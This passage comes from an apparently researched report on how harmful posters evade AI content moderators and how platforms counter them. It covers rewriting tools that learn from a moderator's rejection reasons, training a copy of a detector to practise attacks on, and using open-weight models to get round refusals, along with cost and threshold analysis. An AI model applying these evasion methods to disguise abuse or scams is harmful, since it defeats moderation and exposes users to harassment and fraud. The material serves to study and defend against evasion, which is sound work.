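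Yuvion's developers built this test themselves, using the same kinds of disguise that they used in training, such as sound-alike characters and inserted symbols, which probably gives Yuvion an advantage. EvoHarmBench could have provided a second comparison, but Yuvion wasn't among the thirteen moderators Jian and colleagues tested.

On a fixed test set, Yuvion-32B had a higher average F1 score than Qwen3-32B across four categories (94 against 84), but a lower score for the fifth, spam (57 against 76). Spam scores were generally unstable, and the developers say this is because some normal activity on shopping sites looks like spam. They also report that Yuvion-32B wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of harmless texts, compared with 2.91 per cent for Qwen3-32B. However, those texts were ordinary requests to a chatbot, so the result gives little idea of how the model would treat dialect, reclaimed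 insults or harmless algospeak.

### Defences outside the text

A platform can also make evasion harder by changing what posters learn from each attempt and how many attempts they get. These measures don't depend on recognising a particular disguise. Yang and colleagues mention rate limits, account restrictions and human review as obstacles to repeated attempts, but they don't measure any of them. Public measurements are hard to find elsewhere.

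Rate limits work best against weak disguises, which may take many attempts to succeed. They help much less against the most effective layout in Yang and colleagues' study, which usually got past every moderator on the first attempt. A poster can also practise first on another model, where the platform's limits don't apply.

Less informative rejections should slow down a program like EvoHarmBench's, which learns from the moderator's reasons, though Jian and colleagues didn't test by how much. A poster can still learn from a bare yes or no.

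Account history lets a platform treat the same text differently depending on who posted it. The platform might send a post with a score of 0.5 to a reviewer if the account is a day old or has several recent strikes, and otherwise publish it. Posters can respond by buying accounts or leaving new ones unused until they look established. Using account history also repeats earlier mistakes, because if the moderator wrongly removes a northerner's friendly use of "snarvel", the strike makes the platform more likely to hold that person's next post.

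Coordinated posting leaves evidence that no single post contains. Software can turn each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group posts with similar numbers. Jian and colleagues used this method to sort their evasive posts into patterns. If a platform did the same with live posts, a reviewer who recognised one disguised advertisement could hold every similar post from other accounts. A campaign could try to avoid this by asking a language model to vary its wording more widely. Fans, charities and protesters also post near-identical messages, so similarity alone is weak evidence of abuse.

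In a random audit, people read a random sample of the posts that the moderator passed. Of these measures, only audits can reveal a disguise that nobody has reported or thought to look for. They are slow because misses are rare. If 0.7 per cent of posts break the rules and the moderator misses a quarter of those, fewer than two in every 1,000 posts it passes are misses. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on each post would need about 11 hours to read all 1,000. Audits therefore remove very few posts directly, but a new code word found this way can be added to the slang list and the next round of training.

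### What a stricter threshold does

The simplest way to catch more disguised posts is to lower the score threshold for removal. In an invented example, a platform that receives 100,000 posts removes those scoring above 0.9 and considers lowering the threshold to 0.6.

| Type of post | Number | Removed above 0.9 | Removed above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain violations | 500 | 450 | 485 |
| Disguised violations | 200 | 50 | 110 |
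| Harmless posts with algospeak, dialect or reclaimed words | 2,000 | 20 | 160 |
| Other harmless posts | 97,300 | 97 | 389 |

The stricter threshold catches 55 per cent of the disguised violations instead of 25 per cent, and overall recall rises from 71 to 85 per cent. But wrongful removals rise from 117 to 549, so precision falls from 81 to 52 per cent. For each additional violation caught, four or five more harmless posts are wrongly removed. People who write in algospeak or dialect, or use reclaimed words, wrote 2 per cent of the harmless posts but nearly a third of the additional posts wrongly removed.

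The platform could instead send reviewers the 527 posts that score between 0.6 and 0.9. Reviewing them would take about six hours at 40 seconds each. A platform with 100 million posts a day would need more than 700 reviewers working eight-hour shifts to do the same.

Thresholds in real classifiers also have large effects on plain posts. In Yang and colleagues' tests, four older classifiers caught 60 to 69 per cent of plainly written harmful sentences at a threshold of 0.5, but only 47 to 50 per cent at 0.9. But even the best threshold for Perspective or Azure AI Content Safety helped very little against hidden layouts, and extreme settings made both tools much less accurate on a balanced mix of harmful and harmless sentences. No threshold can separate a disguised post from an ordinary hotel review if the disguise lowers the post's score to the same level.

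### Dialect, reclaimed words and algospeak

Communities sometimes reclaim an insult aimed at them and use it with pride or affection. A northerner who writes "Us snarvels look after our own" uses the same word as a harasser. A defence that helps the moderator find "snarvel" in all its spellings will also lead it to find more posts like this one.

Chance and Chang (*Policy Over Purpose*, 2026) tested how moderators handle three real slurs in 300 posts. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers compared four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, with four systems built for moderation and with Perspective. None reliably matched the community members' judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Being built for moderation made little difference.

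The written policies don't fully explain these errors. Llama Guard 3's policy prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people because of personal characteristics, and a friendly use of a reclaimed word does neither. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly mentions racial slurs, so its mistakes are less surprising.

Chance and Chang also tried adding explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt could use these explanations, which changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. This is discouraging for platforms that hope to correct wrongful removals by adding a sentence to the policy.

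Almost half of the study's posts came from DynaHate, whose annotators wrote them to fool a classifier, so they may not resemble everyday conversation. The researchers also counted any flag from Llama Guard 3 as a verdict that the slur was derogatory, though the model may have flagged the post for another reason, such as sexual content.

Dialect causes similar trouble. Chance and Chang cite earlier research showing that hate speech classifiers associate features of African American English with toxicity. Robustness training could make this worse if the disguised examples are all harmful, because the classifier would learn to associate non-standard spelling with harm. A platform could try to prevent this by adding harmless posts in dialect and algospeak to the training data, as Lee and colleagues did with disguised neutral sentences. It would also need members of the communities that write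 this way to label the posts.

### Delay, computing cost and the right to reasons

Each extra step takes time and computing power. A moderator can give its verdict in a single token, but a model that restores a post's plain meaning has to write out the whole post. For a post of 40 tokens, that is about 40 times as much output. A platform can hold the post until all the checks are finished, which annoys users, or publish it first and let some people read it before then.

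Platforms can save money by applying the expensive steps only to suspicious posts. A simple program can recognise a spelling like "sn4rvel" as unusual, but it misses code words and good homophones because they look like ordinary language. Posts containing these are the ones that most need a slang list or a second reading.

EU law also limits secrecy measures such as vague rejections and secret demotion. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post, including the facts behind the decision and any use of automated tools. The article exempts deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes, so a platform can withhold its reasons from a spammer, but it must give a harasser the same kind of explanation as a sex educator whose post it removed by mistake.

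## Does generative AI favour the posters or the platforms?

Generative AI has made it cheaper both to disguise posts and to moderate them, and public evidence doesn't show which side has gained more. In laboratory tests, posters evade moderation very well if they have a capable model that complies with their requests. In published cases from real platforms, operators mostly used AI to write and translate, and their audience size seems to have depended more on their accounts than on their wording. A rough calculation suggests that the price of a replacement account matters far more to a poster than the price of the AI.

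### What each side gains

Posters who want twenty versions of an insult no longer have to write them all themselves, because a language model can produce them in seconds, including in languages the poster doesn't speak. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes scammers who mass-produce profiles and adapt their lures to different languages, and influence operators who use invented personas to address diasporas in their native languages.

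AI also makes it easy to post in volume. Shen and colleagues cite the case of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously racist board on 4chan. Bots using it published 15,000 posts in one day, about a tenth of all posts on the site. But 4chan tolerates a lot of hateful content, so the bots had little moderation to evade.

Generative AI gives platforms moderators that consider context and follow a policy that staff can change by editing a prompt. It also helps platforms moderate in more languages. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's older systems covered about 80 languages, while the new ones cover the languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online. Meta also says that in early tests, the new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. It doesn't explain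 how it produced these figures, and a system can cover a language without recognising its slang. But even a mediocre moderator could be a large improvement in Arabic, for which Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter had far too few reviewers.

A platform can also attack its own moderator. It can run a rewriting program like EvoHarmBench's as often as it likes, with full access to the moderator's reasons and no risk of a ban. It can then train the moderator on the rewrites it failed to catch.

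### How much depends on the rewriting model

Jian and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to rewrite posts for EvoHarmBench's main results. They then repeated the test against Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other rewriting models. The table gives the share of rewrites that got past Gemini and kept the original meaning.

| Type of post | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 94.3% | 51.3% | 14.4% |
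| Advertising outside contacts | 81.6% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| Spam | 72.4% | 53.8% | 27.1% |
| Gambling and fraud | 71.2% | 35.3% | 7.1% |
| Abuse | 48.3% | 24.0% | 1.2% |
| Overall | 73.0% | 39.9% | 12.3% |

GPT-5.5 did badly mainly because it wouldn't do the job. In 79.5 per cent of cases, it refused, produced a harmless version or returned a warning. It made a real attempt in the other 20.5 per cent, and about 60 per cent of those attempts succeeded. The rest, 8.2 per cent of all cases, failed because Gemini blocked the rewrite or the original meaning was lost. GPT-5.5 may have accepted only the milder requests, but its success rate when it tried suggests that a poster who got round its refusals could succeed in much more than 12.3 per cent of all cases.

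Gemini missed 37.1 per cent of the posts as users had originally disguised them, and twelve rounds of rewriting with Qwen3-32B barely raised that rate. With DeepSeek, the rate nearly doubled.

Each of these tests used a different model to write the rewrites, judge whether they had kept the original meaning, and plan the next strategy. Some of the gap could therefore come from a stricter judge. Using one model to judge all three sets of rewrites would have settled this.

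DeepSeek has published the weights of V3.2-Exp (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone with a server that has several powerful graphics cards can run a private copy. Others can rent access from companies that host the model. OpenAI can make GPT-5.5 refuse requests and can ban customers who misuse it, but nobody can recall a downloaded model or see what its owner does with it. Refusals may stop a casual harasser who tries one chatbot and gives up, but they do much less against an organised group that can switch models.

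OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such group. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

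Refusals can also hinder defence. A platform that asked GPT-5.5 for evasive posts to train its moderator would probably run into the same refusals. Jian and colleagues chose DeepSeek partly because it was less cautious than the leading commercial models.

### Practising on a copy of the detector

An attacker can avoid most rejections by building a copy of the detector and testing posts on the copy first. Shen and colleagues sent thousands of machine-written texts to each of three detectors and trained a small RoBERTa model to reproduce each detector's outputs. The copies' outputs matched the originals' on 94 to 96 per cent of the test texts. The researchers then used TextFooler to alter each hateful sample until the copy no longer flagged it, and submitted the result to the real detector once.

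| | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, direct attack | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Success rate after practising on a copy | 47.1% | 32.7% | 49.6% |
| Queries to the real detector per sample, direct attack | 329 | 222 | 207 |
| Queries to the real detector per sample, with a copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seconds per sample, direct attack | 37.9 | 60.8 | 1.8 |
| Seconds per sample, with a copy | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

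The paper reports that copying made the attack 13 to 21 times faster against Perspective and OpenAI's service, where the direct attack had to wait for hundreds of answers over the internet. It saved no time against TweetHate, which anyone can download and run. Copying also cut the success rate by half to two-thirds. An attacker with a copy would therefore produce about six times as many successful samples per hour as a direct attacker against the two online services, but less than half as many against TweetHate.

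The samples that succeeded this way may also have lost more of their hateful meaning. TextFooler changed 19 per cent of the words when it worked from the copy of Perspective, compared with 12 per cent when it attacked Perspective directly. Shen and colleagues had people check whether the altered samples were still hateful, but only for the direct attacks.

For someone posting on a platform, avoiding rejections matters more than saving seconds. With a copy, the attacker would face about one rejection for every success against Perspective and two against OpenAI's service. But training the copy took about 5,800 answers from the real detector, half of them for hateful texts. Perspective and OpenAI's service score any text a customer sends. A platform usually gives a verdict only on something a user has posted, so copying its moderator this way would mean publishing thousands of hateful posts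 and recording which ones disappeared. Shen and colleagues point out that a defender has the best chance of noticing the attack at this stage. A much cruder copy, trained on only 100 answers, still got 23 per cent of the samples past TweetHate.

All three detectors are trained classifiers. A small copy might be worse at imitating a language model that applies a long policy, but a poster may not need a copy. If the platform uses a commercial model, the poster can pay for access to the same model and guess the policy. Even practising on a different model helps, as EvoHarmBench's borrowed rewrites showed.

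### What the threat reports document

AI companies and platforms regularly publish reports on the operations they have shut down. These reports are good evidence that posters use generative AI, but they seldom show that using it got a post past a moderator. A harmful post may stay up because nobody checked it, or because its text broke no rule.

The second explanation is especially likely for influence operations, which make up six of the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). If a Russian operator poses as an American and complains about foreign aid, the deception is in the account's claimed identity. The same words from a real American would be allowed, so a moderator that reads only the text has no reason to remove the post.

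A user connected with Rybar, a pro-Russian network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six accounts on X each posted one. The most viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably explain the difference better than the use of AI does.

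The campaign against Takaichi had hardly any audience. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days. Many of the accounts OpenAI found were created in late October, a pattern that a platform can detect without reading any posts. OpenAI reported two other operations in 2026 that also had little reach. It says that a Russian group posted comments on five platforms to relatively small audiences, and it put a campaign about technology and tariffs in the lowest category of a scale for measuring influence.

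These cases can't show that AI-assisted campaigns usually fail, because they include only campaigns that somebody caught. An operator who ran a local model and avoided detection by the platform would appear in neither company's reports.

#### Evasion without disguised words

Some of the clearest evidence of evasion doesn't involve rewriting text. Meta sued a Vietnamese advertiser over cloaking, in which a website shows the platform's reviewers a harmless page and shows other visitors the scam. Meta also sent cease-and-desist letters to eight marketing consultants who advertised that they could evade its enforcement. So there is a market for evasion, but cloaking doesn't require a language model, and better moderation of text wouldn't stop it.

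Scammers can also keep the incriminating part of a scam out of their public posts. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes syndicates that post convincing lifestyle content, then move their targets to private messages and other apps. In a scam that OpenAI calls Date Bait, adverts for a dating service led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where the scammers demanded money. The scammers' records suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. AI helped them hold more conversations, mostly where the original platform's moderator couldn't read them.

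Operators can use moderation against other people, and such operations benefit when a moderator is too strict. The user behind the Takaichi plan also described provoking a Chinese dissident on X into arguments and then filing thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the dissident's account, but not that the reports were the cause.

#### What platform figures show

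Meta removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, along with 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres. These figures don't show whether Meta is gaining ground, because they don't include the scams it missed. PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* cites internal documents estimating that users see 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. That estimate appears to count each time an advert is shown, so it isn't directly comparable with the number removed.

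Scam adverts can stay up even when a platform's moderator detects them. Fortune (2025) describes a Reuters investigation which found that about $3 billion of Meta's 2024 advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned products. A company may be slow to act on adverts that earn it this much, however good its moderator is.

Prevalence is a better measure of the overall balance, and it has barely changed. Apart from the fall in nudity on Facebook, the only exception Meta reports for the first half of 2026 is a rise of 0.05 percentage points in violent and graphic content on both Facebook and Instagram, which it attributes to world events. These figures show no sign of a surge in AI-written abuse, though the labellers may have missed disguised posts.

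### What a successful post costs

Model prices change often, so suppose that posters and platforms both pay $1 per million tokens. If the policy and the post together come to 1,000 tokens, the platform pays a tenth of a cent to screen each post.

Meta says users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter on Facebook and Instagram. Screening 300 billion of them with a language model would cost $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. That is less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue, which was about $180 billion going by Fortune's figures. If a cheap classifier passed only one post in twenty to the language model, the model would cost $60 million a year. People would cost far more. EvoHarmBench's annotators earned about 2.45 yuan (roughly 35 US cents) a post, or 350 times the model's cost, although they also had to explain each disguise.

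An evader pays only for the posts being disguised, but may lose accounts along the way. If every attempt has the same chance of passing, the average cost of one successful post is

C = r/p + ((1 − p)/p) × (A/k)

where r is the cost of rewriting the post once, p is the chance that a rewrite passes, A is the price of a replacement account and k is the number of rejections an account survives. The first term is the cost of all the rewriting, and the second is the cost of the accounts used up by rejections.

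Suppose each rewrite uses 2,000 tokens, so r is $0.002, and an account survives five rejections. The Star's figure of $0.08 for verifying a fake Facebook account gives a minimum for A. The other two account prices in the table are invented examples for accounts with some history or a following.

| Price of a replacement account | 10% of rewrites pass | 50% pass | 73% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | $0.16 | $0.02 | $0.01 |
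| $5 | $9.02 | $1.00 | $0.37 |
| $50 | $90.02 | $10.00 | $3.70 |

The result depends mainly on the cost of a rejection, A/k. Raising the account price from 8 cents to $5 makes a successful post roughly 50 times as expensive, while doubling the price of the model adds 2 cents at most. Cheaper AI therefore does little for a poster who could already afford it, unless it also raises the chance of passing, which matters a great deal. An evader who practises on another model and then gets half of the rewrites through has the costs in the middle column from the start.

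The platform will usually spend much more than the evaders do. On a platform with 100 million posts a day, screening everything would cost $100,000 a day. If 0.7 per cent of the posts broke the rules and a tenth of those were disguised, evaders would be submitting 70,000 disguised posts a day. With cheap accounts and a 50 per cent chance of passing, they would get 35,000 through for about $700. But the platform's $100,000 also pays for catching plain violations, and the platform only has to make a successful post cost more than it earns, not outspend the evaders. A spam post that brings in 5 cents is profitable if it costs 2 cents but loses money if it costs 16. With $5 accounts, the spammer would lose money even if 73 per cent of the rewrites passed.

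It is hard to establish how much evaders lose when a platform disables their accounts. Meta disabled over 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres in one joint operation with police (Meta, 2026). At 8 cents each, the syndicates could verify 150,000 new accounts for $12,000. They would also lose every conversation in progress and any trust the old accounts had built up, which could be worth far more than $12,000. AI may reduce the work of running the replacements. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms.

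Accounts evidently remain easy to create in bulk. Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *Scam Protection Center*, 99.9 per cent of them before anyone reported them. Many of these accounts probably never published anything. On the assumptions in the table, making new accounts harder to get would hurt evaders more than making moderators modestly better at reading disguised posts.

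### Where the balance differs

Spammers are the most sensitive to cost, because each post earns so little. Paying $9 to get each post through would make spamming unprofitable, but it might not deter a harasser, who may want to reach only one person and may not care about money.

The need to be understood holds harassers back more, and abuse had the lowest success rate with all three rewriting models in Jian and colleagues' comparison. A harasser using a personal account with years of photos and friends also has more to lose than one using a new account bought for the purpose.

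Small platforms can afford the model. At a tenth of a cent per post, a forum with 10,000 posts a day would pay $10 a day. They are less able to pay people to update a slang list, audit the posts it approves or trace connected accounts. A small free model would save money, but it is a weaker moderator, and posters can download it to practise on. Meta argues that defenders who share what their AI finds will have the lasting advantage, which would help small platforms only if the large ones included them. But a small forum offers a spammer a small audience, and its volunteer moderators may know the members' slang better than any model does.

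Silent removal misleads evaders who learn from each verdict, but it can also save them money. If a hidden post leads to no strike, the evader keeps the account, and the second term of the formula disappears. In the table's first column, with a $5 account, the cost of a visible post would fall from $9.02 to 2 cents. That suits a spammer who posts thousands of messages and only counts clicks. A platform could respond by hiding the posts and banning the accounts later in one batch, so the evader would pay for the rejections without learning which wording had caused them. In the EU, the duty to give reasons would limit this tactic to high-volume commercial deception.
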